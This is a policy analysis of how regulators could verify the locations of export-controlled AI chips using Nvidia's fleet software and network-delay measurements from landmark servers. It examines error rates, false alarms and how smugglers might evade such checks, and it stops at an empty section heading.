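The compute zone is an optional label that the operator can enter when enrolling a machine, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide. Nvidia's *Inventory* page explains that a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". An earlier manual, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, gives data centres, states and countries as examples of zones, so one operator might enter "Cyberjaya" and another "Malaysia". Although the label appears in a monitoring tool, the operator declares it. If BIS compared it with the address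 on a licence, it would be comparing one declaration with another.

The location field would count as an attested location only if the GPU itself signed the reply that Nvidia times. Otherwise the delay shows where the agent's server is, and BIS has to trust the agent's claim that the GPU is in that server. BIS would also need the reply time, the position of Nvidia's server and the assumed signal speed. Without them it couldn't tell whether "Malaysia" meant that the chip must be there or was only the software's best estimate.

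### What an auditor would receive

Operators can download an inventory of their machines, digitally signed by Nvidia, which the company recommends for regulatory compliance and audits. Anyone with Nvidia's public key, including BIS, can confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that the operator hasn't edited it since. The signature doesn't prove that every entry is true. If the operator labelled a machine with the wrong compute zone, the signed file would contain that error.

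The operator can also limit a report to certain dates, zones or groups of machines. An auditor would have to ask for a report on the whole fleet, because a valid report might otherwise cover only part of it.

The inventory could still be very useful for reconciliation. It lists each machine's enrolment date and any removal date, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page. BIS could compare those dates with the owner's filings and ask what happened to a machine that left the list. It would have to ask fairly soon, or get operators to change their settings, because data is kept for 365 days by default, according to the version 1.1 guide.

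An early version of the software showed duplicate serial numbers for GPUs in the GB200, a Blackwell product, until Nvidia fixed the fault. If an auditor had matched that list against a registry, some chips would have seemed to be missing because their serial numbers were wrong.

### The requirement for cloud providers

When Nvidia announced the neocloud requirement on 30 November, it described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. As that wording suggests, the customer runs the tool and shows BIS the results. Nvidia didn't say that BIS could access the data directly or order its own readings.

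Nvidia had reportedly already required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme as a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The November requirement covers more of the world but still applies to only one kind of customer.

The companies that signed up voluntarily are unlikely to be the ones that worry BIS most. Honest sellers in a region under suspicion have good reason to want evidence of where their chips are. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

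A shell company that buys servers only to ship them elsewhere has no reason to install the agent, and it may never switch the servers on. While the tool was optional, a missing reading meant little, because most owners had never enrolled their chips. Once Nvidia enforces the requirement, a neocloud that has bought 2,000 GPUs and enrolled 400 will at least have to explain the other 1,600. Nvidia says it will also keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery, so it could send somebody to look for the missing GPUs.

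## Comparing a named site with a country-sized region

Suppose BIS had a registry entry giving the data centre's coordinates for each of the 2,000 GPUs in Cyberjaya, and a signed, timed reply from each chip. The entry gives a building, while the reply gives a region that may cover parts of several countries. BIS would have to match each entry to the reply from the same chip before comparing their locations.

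### Matching the records

BIS would link the two records using the chip's cryptographic key. According to a later IAPS implementation note, GPUs mostly can't run the exchange with a landmark themselves, so the server's main processor does it. BIS should therefore match the GPU's own signature rather than the identity of the server that relayed it.

BIS can't make a comparison when a chip replies but has no entry in the filing, or has an entry but never replies. Replies using the same key can also come from two places. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 2 ms, and one in Hong Kong does too a minute later, a single chip can't have sent both. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) explains that anyone who manages to read a chip's private key, including its owner, can load it onto a second chip somewhere else. If only the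 second chip replies, BIS will compare the filing with the wrong chip's location.

BIS should also compare each reading with the entry that was true when the landmark took it, which isn't always the newest entry or the one BIS held that day. Suppose the operator moves 80 GPUs on 10 March from Cyberjaya to Johor Bahru, just across the water from Singapore, and reports the move on 24 March. On 15 March a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 1 ms, which puts that GPU within 100 km of the landmark. The reading contradicts the register as it stood on 15 March but agrees with the corrected one. BIS would need to keep old versions of each entry and repeat the comparison when a late filing arrives.

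Then BIS checks the custody status, and only chips recorded as installed go on to the map.

### Three questions about one region

People who write about location verification want to verify different things. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location verification would flag chips "outside their intended locations", and EconoTimes describes Nvidia's tool in similar terms. The IAPS note describes a more modest aim, confirming that chips stay in permitted countries. The House bill, as Rehman quotes it, requires a way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". But one method it would accept is an audit at the customer's "approved destination", a much smaller area than everywhere outside China.

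A regulator should keep these questions separate, because a reading can settle one without settling the others. In the table below, prohibited territory means anywhere the chip's export authorisation could never allow it to be, such as China for a Blackwell chip.

| Question | Yes | No | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip at the declared site? | The whole region is inside the site | The region and the site don't overlap | The region includes the site and other places |
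| Is it in the declared country? | The whole region is inside the country | The region and the country don't overlap | The region is partly inside the country |
| Is it outside prohibited territory? | No part of the region is prohibited | The whole region is prohibited | Part of the region is prohibited |

All three rows follow the same rule. Let R be the attested location and T the set of places that would make the answer yes. The answer is yes if R ⊆ T (R lies inside T), no if R ∩ T = ∅ (they don't overlap), and undetermined otherwise. A "no" to the site question is a conflict because the attested location excludes the place in the filing.

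The regulator must also decide what to exclude from R. Excluding open sea is easy to defend, but excluding North Korea from the circle around Osaka, as IAPS does, relies on a judgement about networks. If North Korea stays in the circle, the Tokyo chip's reading is undetermined under the strict rule. BIS should record these exclusions so that later readers can see which part of a "yes" came from the reply time.

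With any realistic reading, the answer to the site question is either "no" or "undetermined". A large data centre might cover a few tenths of a square kilometre. Even at CSET's best-case accuracy of 20 miles, the region where the chip could be covers about 3,200 square kilometres, so it can't fit inside the building. The answer is "undetermined" if the region overlaps the building, and "no" if it misses the building entirely, in which case the filing is wrong.

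In export control, counting a chip as verified whenever its declared site falls somewhere in the region would reward delay. A company with a chip in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on the Baltic, could register it in nearby Gdansk, Poland, and delay its replies until the region covered both cities. IAPS writes that some researchers who designed timing checks for cloud data use roughly this rule, apparently regardless of what else the region contains. That may be fine for a cloud customer that wants some assurance about where its files are.

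### Why only a fast reply can contradict a filing

A slow reply gives a wide circle around the landmark, and a slower one gives a wider circle with the same centre. If the declared site was inside the first circle, it is inside the second too. No amount of delay can therefore create a conflict for a chip that is where its owner says it is. A conflict requires a reply too fast to have come from the declared site:

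round-trip time (ms) < distance from landmark to declared site (km) ÷ 100

For Cyberjaya, a reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 25 km away, would contradict the filing only if it arrived in less than a quarter of a millisecond, which will almost never happen in practice. The limit is 3 ms for a landmark in Singapore and 25 ms for one in Hong Kong. The landmarks closest to the declared site are therefore good for showing that a chip is still in the area but nearly useless for showing that it has left.

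This is a problem for the IAPS note's proposal that the first landmark a chip contacts should pass the chip's address to other landmarks "within range of the chip's claimed location". If that means landmarks around Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, a chip running in Shenzhen would reply slowly to all of them, and every result would be undetermined. A fast reply to a landmark near Shenzhen could prove the filing wrong, but no landmark there would have timed the chip. Landmarks near the likely destinations of smuggled chips should time every chip, wherever its owner claims it is.

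Putting those landmarks inside China would give the clearest readings, but IAPS warns that Chinese agents could gain physical access to them. It cites a study in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the calculated location by about 700 km. Landmarks in Hong Kong would have the same weakness. A landmark in Hanoi might work instead, since Hanoi is about 2,000 km from Cyberjaya but less than 900 km from Shenzhen. A chip in Shenzhen could reply to it in as little as 9 ms, and any reply under 20 ms would rule out Cyberjaya.

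A smuggler can respond by deliberately slowing the chip's replies. This can turn a "no" into an undetermined result, but it can't produce a "yes". O'Gara and colleagues conclude that slow replies are not much of a problem for a regulator, because it can treat a chip as being in a restricted location whenever the readings can't rule that out. IAPS suggests a similar cut-off time.

This is a sensible reason to measure again, but it goes too far as a finding about the chip, because a company with a poor network connection would get the same record as a smuggler. O'Gara and colleagues list false positives, and the disruption they could cause to chip users, as an open research problem. BIS can avoid part of that problem by recording "undetermined" separately from "no", even if it follows up on both.

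The protection for honest owners also depends on using a physical limit. The IAPS note instead proposes timing replies between landmarks and drawing a curve of the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the observations below it. This gives smaller, more useful regions. But the other 5 per cent of observations came from machines farther apart than the curve allows, usually because their connection was unusually direct. A lawful chip with an excellent connection could therefore reply so quickly that it appears to be somewhere else. And if the software reports a single most likely point instead of a region, a slow reply can move that point across a border.

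### Three milliseconds from Singapore

Suppose a landmark in central Singapore gets a reply in 3 ms from a chip declared to be at a data centre elsewhere on the island. The chip can then be at most 300 km from the landmark.

The signal's travel time rules out China, so the chip is outside prohibited territory. Even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be no more than 450 km from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away.

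The reading is much less useful for determining the country. The circle contains Singapore, all of the Malaysian state of Johor, the Indonesian islands to the south and part of Sumatra. A faster reply would shrink the circle, but even a 20-mile circle around central Singapore reaches into Johor. Singapore is only about 50 km across at its widest, and a causeway roughly a kilometre long connects it to Johor Bahru. Timing will therefore almost never confirm that a chip in Singapore is in that country, and a rule that flagged every region crossing a border would flag every chip there.

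As for the site, every data centre in Singapore and Johor is inside the circle, so the reading can't pick out the declared one.

Suppose the same chip had a declared site in Cyberjaya, about 300 km from central Singapore and almost exactly on the edge of the circle. The same 3 ms would contradict the filing if measured from a landmark at the eastern end of the island, slightly more than 300 km from Cyberjaya, but not from one at the western end, which is slightly closer than 300 km. BIS shouldn't accuse anyone on so narrow a margin. One reasonable safeguard would be to declare a conflict only if it remains when the distance is recalculated at the vacuum speed of light. For Cyberjaya, that would require a reply to central Singapore in under 2 ms.

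The table applies the rules to this case and a few others, counting Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

| Declared site | Reading | At the site? | In the country? | Outside China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 ms to Singapore | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes |
| Cyberjaya | 3 ms to Hong Kong | No | No | No |
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms to Osaka | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes |
| Tokyo | 48.48 ms to Osaka | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
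| Tokyo | 10 ms to Taipei | No | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The Taipei reading puts the chip within 1,000 km of Taipei. Tokyo is about 2,100 km away, so the filing is wrong. But the circle includes Shanghai as well as some of Japan's southern islands, which stretch almost to Taiwan. BIS would know that the chip had moved, but not whether it had left Japan or reached China.

### A data centre in Gdansk

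IAPS uses Gdansk and Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart, as an example of locating chips near a border. To rule out the city of Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk must receive a reply in under about 1 ms. Ruling out the whole exclave requires a reply in about 0.65 ms, because the Russian border is some 65 km from Gdansk at its nearest point.

Moving the landmark doesn't get around this. A landmark 100 km west of Gdansk would be about 200 km from Kaliningrad and could accept a reply in 2 ms. But the signal would use 1 ms of that just travelling to Gdansk and back, which leaves 1 ms for everything else, exactly as before. The general limit follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

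extra delay allowed (ms) ≤ distance from the site to prohibited territory (km) ÷ 100

Extra delay here means all the time beyond what a signal would take on a straight run through fibre. It includes delay from indirect cables and network equipment, and the chip's signing time unless the regulator subtracts it. A lawful chip with more extra delay than this can't show that it is outside prohibited territory, however many landmarks BIS builds.

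A site in Tokyo is more than 1,000 km from China, so the allowance is over 10 ms if the landmark is also in Tokyo. In the IAPS example, the landmark is in Osaka, which is 400 km from Tokyo and 950 km from the nearest corner of China, so the allowance falls to 5.5 ms. The Tokyo chip used 5.3 ms of that, so a slightly worse connection would have made the result undetermined.

The IAPS implementation note singles out two other borders for especially dense landmarks, those between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, which allows 1.3 ms for a site on the nearest stretch of Taiwan's coast. Seoul is only about 40 km from North Korea. A regulator that shares IAPS's view of North Korean networks could ignore that border and use the distance to China instead, but that reasoning does not apply to Taiwan or Gdansk.

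If an honest data centre in Gdansk normally responds in 2 or 3 ms, all three questions will stay undetermined for every one of its chips, however often BIS repeats the reading. Under the assume-the-worst rule, each of those chips is a false alarm. Using estimates instead of bounds might make this worse. The IAPS note cites research with a median error under 100 km as adequate for telling whether chips are still in permitted countries. That is accurate enough to tell Tokyo from Shanghai, but a 100 km error to the east would place a Gdansk chip in Russia.

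BIS could avoid flagging the correctly declared data centre in Gdansk by raising the limit to 3 ms, but some chips in Kaliningrad would then pass too. A smuggler could also rent a private fibre between the two cities, which IAPS very roughly prices at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Light travels no faster in a private fibre, so a chip in Kaliningrad still couldn't respond within 1 ms. But it could avoid the usual congestion and detours and respond in perhaps 1.3 ms, sooner than the chips in Gdansk. No time limit would then separate the two groups, and BIS would need another kind of evidence.

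### Moves that stay inside the country

Country-sized regions also hide violations. Suppose the operator in Cyberjaya sells 500 of its GPUs to a company with a Chinese parent, which installs them 50 km away on the other side of Kuala Lumpur. The reply time to the Kuala Lumpur landmark might change by a fraction of a millisecond, and none of the three answers would change. Yet BIS would presumably have refused the buyer a licence, and an operator in the Data Center Validated End User programme would also be breaking the programme's terms.

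In a large country with few landmarks, much longer moves could go unnoticed. The handful of landmarks that IAPS proposes for South America would probably work well for showing that chips are not in China. But if a company in São Paulo moved its chips to Fortaleza, some 2,400 km away, the São Paulo landmark would get slower replies and the results would be undetermined. A landmark near Fortaleza would be needed to contradict the filing, but a plan designed around China wouldn't need one there.

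The House bill's wording would permit this gap because its test concerns diversion to destinations of concern. But BIS now requires licences for Brazil, so a sale within Brazil may matter a good deal to the agency even if the chip never leaves the country.

A partial remedy is for machines to monitor whether they are still together. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor who co-founded the security firm Caspia Technologies, describes systems that constantly check whether their neighbours are still there and detect when one is removed. "So you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together," he says. If an inspector had confirmed the whole group in Cyberjaya in March, unbroken contact between the machines would make it likely that no small batch had left since. A company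 might defeat the check by moving the entire group at once, but 2,000 GPUs are harder to move unnoticed than 80, and switching them off for the journey would leave a gap in the record.

### What more precision would cost

Money is not the main obstacle to adding landmarks. IAPS has estimated that a network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer, so Avellar and Grunewald put the annual cost at $2.5 million to $12.5 million. That is far more than IAPS first estimated, but small compared with the trade the network is meant to police. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. Those figures imply a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, which is more than the annual cost of running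 a landmark.

More landmarks would help most where a lawful site is far from both prohibited territory and the nearest landmark, as in the Tokyo example. They would also help with domestic moves. They would do little for Gdansk once the city had a landmark with a good connection, and nothing would make them precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru.

For sites near borders, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite signals that are harder to fake than ordinary GPS, such as the authenticated service of Europe's Galileo system or the commercial Satellite Time and Location service. A receiver can check that an authenticated signal came from the satellite operator. The owner would have to install an antenna, and some of these services charge for access. The site might also need a secure clock, because an attacker could record a genuine signal and replay it later somewhere else.

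CSET is less hopeful about satellites in general. It judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies currently pass. Authentication protects GPS against fake signals, but a genuine signal shows only where the antenna is. An antenna in Gdansk could be connected by cable to a chip in Kaliningrad. A tamper-resistant receiver at the site could close that gap by timing the chip's replies over a few metres of cable, acting as a landmark inside the building. This would be precise enough even for Singapore, but BIS would have to trust a device on the owner's premises.

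Confirming that chips are at the named site otherwise requires an inspection, in person or by video. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and video checks as moderately effective. In a video check, an auditor directs an employee with a camera around the data centre to show particular racks and serial numbers. The auditor may also ask the employee to hold up a code, because software can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. They propose timed replies as a continuous first check, video for periodic confirmation, and on-site inspections for high-risk exports or anomalies.

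Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for random return requests is better suited to checking which country a chip is in than which site. An owner who gets a chip to the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur within 24 hours has shown that it was probably in Malaysia, but not that it was in Cyberjaya. Even the country is uncertain, because a driver can bring a chip from Singapore in an afternoon. The proposal would require owners to use an established carrier, whose records should show where it collected the parcel.

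All of these methods reveal more than a distance does. Some supporters of location checks consider coarse precision an advantage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that timing would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about the models or data on it. It adds that Nvidia and data-centre operators already collect more sensitive information, such as power use, which could reveal when a company is training a model. The companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

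The point about workloads is strong, but the point about location is weaker in a system that also has declared sites, because the owner has already given the regulator an address. A thief looking for the chips would steal the registry rather than the reply times. Coarse measurement mainly protects places the owner hasn't declared, which are the places BIS wants to know about in export control. It would still limit the damage if somebody stole only the readings, and foreign customers may find a 50-mile circle easier to accept than a satellite receiver.

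Leaving the data with companies would also mean that Nvidia or the exporter, rather than BIS, did the comparison. BIS would hear only about cases that looked like diversion and might never learn of undetermined results. That is tolerable for one slow chip in Tokyo, but BIS might want to know if a customer's entire fleet had returned only undetermined results for a year. It could learn this from a monthly count of each of the three results for each customer, which wouldn't reveal any chip's location.

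### A known place and an unknown user

Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist in Washington, objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's location means little without context. Hoefer's example is a GPU in a Singapore server, which would give the same location reading whether it was running cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

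This is true, and a more precise location wouldn't help. Even if BIS knew which rack a chip was in, it still wouldn't know who was logged in. The objection is stronger now than when Hoefer wrote, because the November rule on remote access concerns chips that a company can misuse without moving them.

But it is an objection to using location alone. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify, each with its own methods. Reconciliation already adds some of the missing context, because the filing identifies an owner and the authorisation specifies what that owner may do. A reading from Singapore is more informative when BIS knows it licensed the chip to a particular company for a particular building there.

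Context also matters less when the two records disagree. If a chip licensed for Cyberjaya responds from within 300 km of Hong Kong, BIS can tell that something is wrong with the filing without knowing who is using the chip. It would still need to check whether the owner had a later authorisation, since some Nvidia chips may lawfully go to China. Hoefer's example is hard because the chip is in a permitted country, where a location measurement can only rule out the worst possibilities.

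Hoefer would rather put the effort into vetting customers, supervising resellers and monitoring cloud services, and warns that false positives would waste honest firms' time and money. The warning is fair for places like Gdansk, especially if BIS assumed the worst about every undetermined result. Hoefer's claim that tracking isn't feasible at scale is less convincing now that Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

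The preferred alternatives can also miss servers that are resold later. Avellar and Grunewald think better customer checks can expose hidden owners before a sale but can't serve as continuing monitoring. A company can pass every check and sell its servers months later. Cloud monitoring wouldn't catch that either if the buyer ran the servers privately. A timed reply might reveal the move if the servers went far enough and ended up near a landmark.

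## How network delay makes honest chips look misplaced

An honest chip can fail a location test because its reply is slow. The landmark's measurement then can't rule out a prohibited country, so the result is undetermined. A regulator can correct for slow networks by learning their usual delays. But if it corrects too much, the region it calculates will exclude the chip's real location, and the owner's accurate filing will conflict with the test result.

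### Where the extra time comes from

Internet providers route traffic according to cost, contracts and the cables they own, so messages often take indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travels 11,050 km. If the reply takes the same path, the detour adds about 35 ms to the round trip and 3,550 km to the distance bound.

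Seoul and Shanghai are a more extreme case. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 ms between them, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, Slovakia, which is about nine times as far away. Light in fibre could travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back in about 9 ms. IAPS doesn't explain the delay, though a detour through California would account for about 200 ms of it. A 356 ms round trip gives an upper limit of 35,600 km on the distance. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this limit rules out no location. Yet in IAPS's other example, the round trip between Shanghai and Osaka took only 48 ms, even though Osaka is farther from Shanghai than Seoul is.

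Two providers in the same country may also have no direct link and exchange their traffic abroad. The IAPS implementation note warns that this can happen where networks are less developed. If the Cyberjaya data centre's provider connected to the Kuala Lumpur landmark's provider only in Singapore, each message would travel about 600 km to cover 25 km, which would add 6 ms to the reply time. A private backbone can have the same effect, because a large cloud company carries traffic over its own cables and may pass it to the public internet only at a gateway in another city. The note therefore recommends putting landmarks in data centres that connect directly to ordinary providers, preferably the ones that chip owners use.

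Congestion is less predictable. When too many messages reach a router at once, some have to queue, and the queue may be gone a second later. Marques and Gasser (2026) point out in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* that a round-trip time also includes the time equipment along the route takes to process and transmit each message.

Firewalls usually block a test instead of slowing it. In *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026) timed machines that had contacted their servers uninvited, typically while scanning the whole internet. When the researchers tried to contact those machines, 53 per cent never answered. A chip behind a similar firewall would look switched off, so owners would have to let landmarks' messages through.

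The server's main processor, which passes the GPU's signed answer to the landmark, can add delay if it is busy. The owner can at least reduce this delay by giving the program that relays the answer priority over other work.

All this makes single readings rather unreliable. Ye and colleagues timed many machines from the same server by two methods at almost the same moment. The two readings differed by a median of 2.8 ms, and in about a quarter of cases by more than 10 ms, enough to change a distance bound by 1,000 km.

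### False negatives and false positives

IAPS estimates that honest chips might fail more than half the time if the test assumes signals travel at the vacuum speed of light. This estimate is tentative and rests on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real ping times. IAPS calls these failures false negatives because the test should confirm that a chip is close enough to a landmark but doesn't. A LessWrong post, *ai compute governance verifying ai chip location*, calls much the same failure a false positive, presumably because it treats the test as an alarm for misplaced chips.

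The difference in labels could easily mislead someone comparing error rates. In both cases the chip is where it should be and the reading is undetermined. The reading becomes a false alarm only if BIS flags the chip.

### Learning from known distances

Landmarks can measure how slow their part of the internet usually is by timing one another. Since the regulator knows where the landmarks are, each exchange gives it a delay and a true distance. Calibration uses these pairs to convert a chip's delay into a smaller, more realistic distance bound than the one based on the speed of light alone.

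Bamba Gueye and three colleagues introduced a method of this kind, constraint-based geolocation, in 2004. Ye and colleagues used it in August 2026 with 42 rented servers in 29 countries. For each server, they plotted round-trip time against distance and drew the tightest straight line that still lay below every point. No other server had replied faster than the line allowed for its distance. If the line is

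round-trip time = a + b × distance

then the bound for a new reading is

distance bound = (round-trip time − a) ÷ b

Suppose a landmark's line has *a* = 1 ms and *b* = 0.014 ms per km. The constant *a* covers delays that don't depend on distance, such as processing, and the slope *b* allows for cables that don't run straight. A reply in 15 ms then gives a bound of 1,000 km, whereas the ordinary fibre formula gives 1,500 km.

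*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) replaced the straight line with a curve. For each delay, the curve gives the distance of the farthest machine in the paper's data that replied within that time. Machines that replied in 30 ms were roughly 400 to 1,500 km away. The fibre formula would allow 3,000 km, so the curve can halve the radius of the circle. But it doesn't show where between 400 and 1,500 km a new machine is.

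Sheng and colleagues, who built their system at the blockchain company Witness Chain, tested it on 450 devices in the United States that belonged to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of probes that measure internet connections. They calculated the farthest each device could be from its claimed location and accepted the claim if that distance was less than 1,000 km. With 450 landmarks, about 5 per cent of honest devices failed the test when the researchers used the curve, compared with about 15 per cent for the straight line and about 33 per cent for the fibre formula.

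Calibration therefore removed most of the failures, but only with many landmarks. Using the curve, 15 per cent of honest devices failed the check with 37 landmarks, and 20 per cent failed with 22. Sheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the variety of internet providers, since a larger group of landmarks is more likely to include a landmark with a good connection to the device.

They also tested 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba that falsely reported being in the mainland United States. The 1,000 km limit caught all of them. A limit of 1,500 km reduced failures among honest devices to 2 per cent but let through a tenth of the false claims. Either limit would be far too loose for Gdansk or Singapore. The IAPS note cites Kohls and Diaz (2022), who achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks. Neither experiment involved AI chips, and both took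 place on dense networks, so a regulator couldn't assume the same error rates in Southeast Asia.

### Why the fastest reply is the one to keep

Congestion can only make a reply slower, so landmarks repeat each test and keep the shortest time. An average would be worse because one badly delayed message would push it up. Sheng and colleagues sent 20 messages, and the IAPS note suggests the same number.

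Network congestion may delay all of twenty messages sent within a few seconds. *Where's Waldo Library?* (2026), a study that identifies libraries' internet addresses, addresses this by repeating any measurement above 10 ms at a different time on a different day and keeping the lower figure. Marques and Gasser likewise keep the lowest reading that each device obtains in a day.

A long measuring period can hide a chip's movement, because a server might be moved before the period ends. If BIS kept only the week's fastest reply, a chip that left Cyberjaya on Wednesday would still appear to be there on Sunday. BIS would do better to keep every reading with its time, and to combine only readings taken so close together that nobody could have moved the chip in between.

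Repeating the measurement also doesn't correct for a detour that every message takes. If all traffic from Cyberjaya to Kuala Lumpur goes through Singapore, even the fastest of a thousand replies will have gone through Singapore.

### Ten bounds at 95 per cent

The calibration curve in the IAPS note covers about 95 per cent of the observations, which sounds safe. But a chip's attested location is the area where all the circles overlap, so a single circle that is too small will exclude the chip's true position. If ten landmarks each have a 95 per cent chance of giving a correct bound, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

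0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An honest chip therefore has a 40 per cent chance that at least one circle excludes its declared site, creating a false conflict. The effect may be smaller at the country level, since the region can miss the data centre and still overlap Malaysia.

The usual fix is to tolerate a few failures. The regulator counts a place as possible if it is inside at least eight or nine of the ten circles, rather than all ten.

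| Failed bounds tolerated out of ten | Chance that the region still includes an honest chip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 99% |

To protect against dishonest landmarks, Sheng and colleagues similarly ignore a set share of the tightest bounds in each direction from the claimed location. This enlarges the region, so the system clears fewer honest machines. They report a 12 per cent error rate when 2 per cent of the landmarks are dishonest, compared with 5 per cent when none are.

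This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which overstates the benefit of tolerating one or two failures. A data centre with an unusually direct connection may respond faster than several landmarks' curves allow, causing several errors at once. Real networks fall between two extremes. If the ten errors always occurred together, all the bounds would hold 95 per cent of the time, but tolerating one or two failures wouldn't help in the other 5 per cent. If no two errors ever occurred together, all ten bounds would hold only half the time, but tolerating one failure would be enough in every remaining case.

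Ye and colleagues found that 7 per cent of the machines that three or four of their servers had timed had circles with no area in common, rising to 36 per cent among those that 20 or more servers had timed. This happened even though the calibration lines allowed for all of the researchers' own observations, not just 95 per cent of them. The researchers think that these machines typically either had faster connections than any in the calibration data or used an address shared by machines in several places. A chip with its own key should avoid the shared-address problem, but it could still have an unusually fast connection.

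The true error rate may be higher than these figures, because the circles can still overlap somewhere when one of them excludes the machine. Adding servers to a calibrated system gives it more chances to be wrong, but it also improves precision. The median radius of the surviving regions fell from 7,442 km with three or four servers to 427 km with 20 or more.

Ignoring the tightest circle can let a smuggled chip go undetected. Suppose a chip with a declared site in Cyberjaya is really in Shenzhen, and only the Hong Kong landmark gets a reply fast enough to contradict the filing. A rule that discards one failed bound would discard that reply. Landmarks in Hanoi and Taipei might provide two more fast replies, which the rule would keep. So the more failures BIS tolerates, the more landmarks it needs near each place where smuggled chips are likely to go.

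BIS could also choose a less ambitious curve. Ye and colleagues cite a 2006 finding by Ethan Katz-Bassett and colleagues that all but 0.04 per cent of measured paths were slower than four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, the bound for IAPS's Tokyo chip shrinks from 933 to 622 km. Ten such bounds would all hold at least 99.6 per cent of the time, whether or not their errors were independent. The finding is 20 years old, and providers have laid many direct cables since, so somebody would need to repeat the measurements. Ye and colleagues used the full speed of light in fibre when trying to prove a claimed location false.

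BIS should probably do the same. A calibrated region is a reasonable guide to which chips to measure again. But if a declared site is outside that region and still possible under the physical limit on signal speed, the conflict is weak evidence against the owner. A calibrated region also can't clear a chip that might be using a private fibre, because calibration assumes an ordinary internet connection.

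### Tests on AI chips

Few tests have been done on the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype for Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also refers to working H100 prototypes, but neither account includes a failure rate for honest chips. According to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, an Nvidia official said the company's own software would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services can.

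The official's remark may not be very reassuring. Marques and Gasser compared four commercial databases of internet addresses with RIPE Atlas timings. On 30 June 2026, between 1.3 and 6.4 per cent of the countries listed for ordinary (IPv4) addresses were physically impossible. Marques and Gasser work for IPinfo, whose database came out best, but the timings they used are public. The comparison also misses wrong countries that are within the distance the timings allow. Nvidia's software uses delay directly and may do better than a database, but the official's remark doesn't include an error rate that a regulator could use.

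The most detailed public test is small. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented Nvidia GPUs from cloud companies and tried to check the companies' claims about them. For a B200, a Blackwell chip, they got readings from 169 RIPE Atlas probes. One probe reported a reply in under a millisecond, though its registered location was much too far away for that. The researchers looked for the location consistent with the most probes, which meant discarding this probe's reading. The remaining 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest probe had a reading of 0.79 ms, which means the chip was within 79 km of it.

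For an older V100, the nearest usable probe gave a circle of 298 km, and the result was within 270 km of the claimed site. An earlier run, on a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, used ordinary pings to 48 landmarks, 30 of which gave a reading. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the run correctly accepted Sofia but also accepted Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay note that networks often give pings low priority and send them by indirect routes. For the B200, which didn't answer pings, they timed an open connection on the server.

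These results show that a well-connected AI server can answer fast enough for useful checks, but they provide very little evidence about how often an honest one would fail. If half of all honest chips failed, two successes in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. The replies also came from the host server, without a signature from the GPU's built-in key, so the test left out some of the delay that a real system would have. The researchers compared their results with the server locations that the cloud companies claimed, which nobody had confirmed by visiting.

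Trade associations say that location checks need validation at global scale before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. But BIS could get a decent estimate of the error rate without a legal requirement covering every chip. It could ask a few dozen operators of data centres that inspectors have already visited to have their chips respond to landmarks for several months, then count how many chips the system fails to clear or puts in the wrong place. The sample should include sites with poor connections, where the system is most likely to misjudge honest owners.

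### When the landmark is in the wrong place

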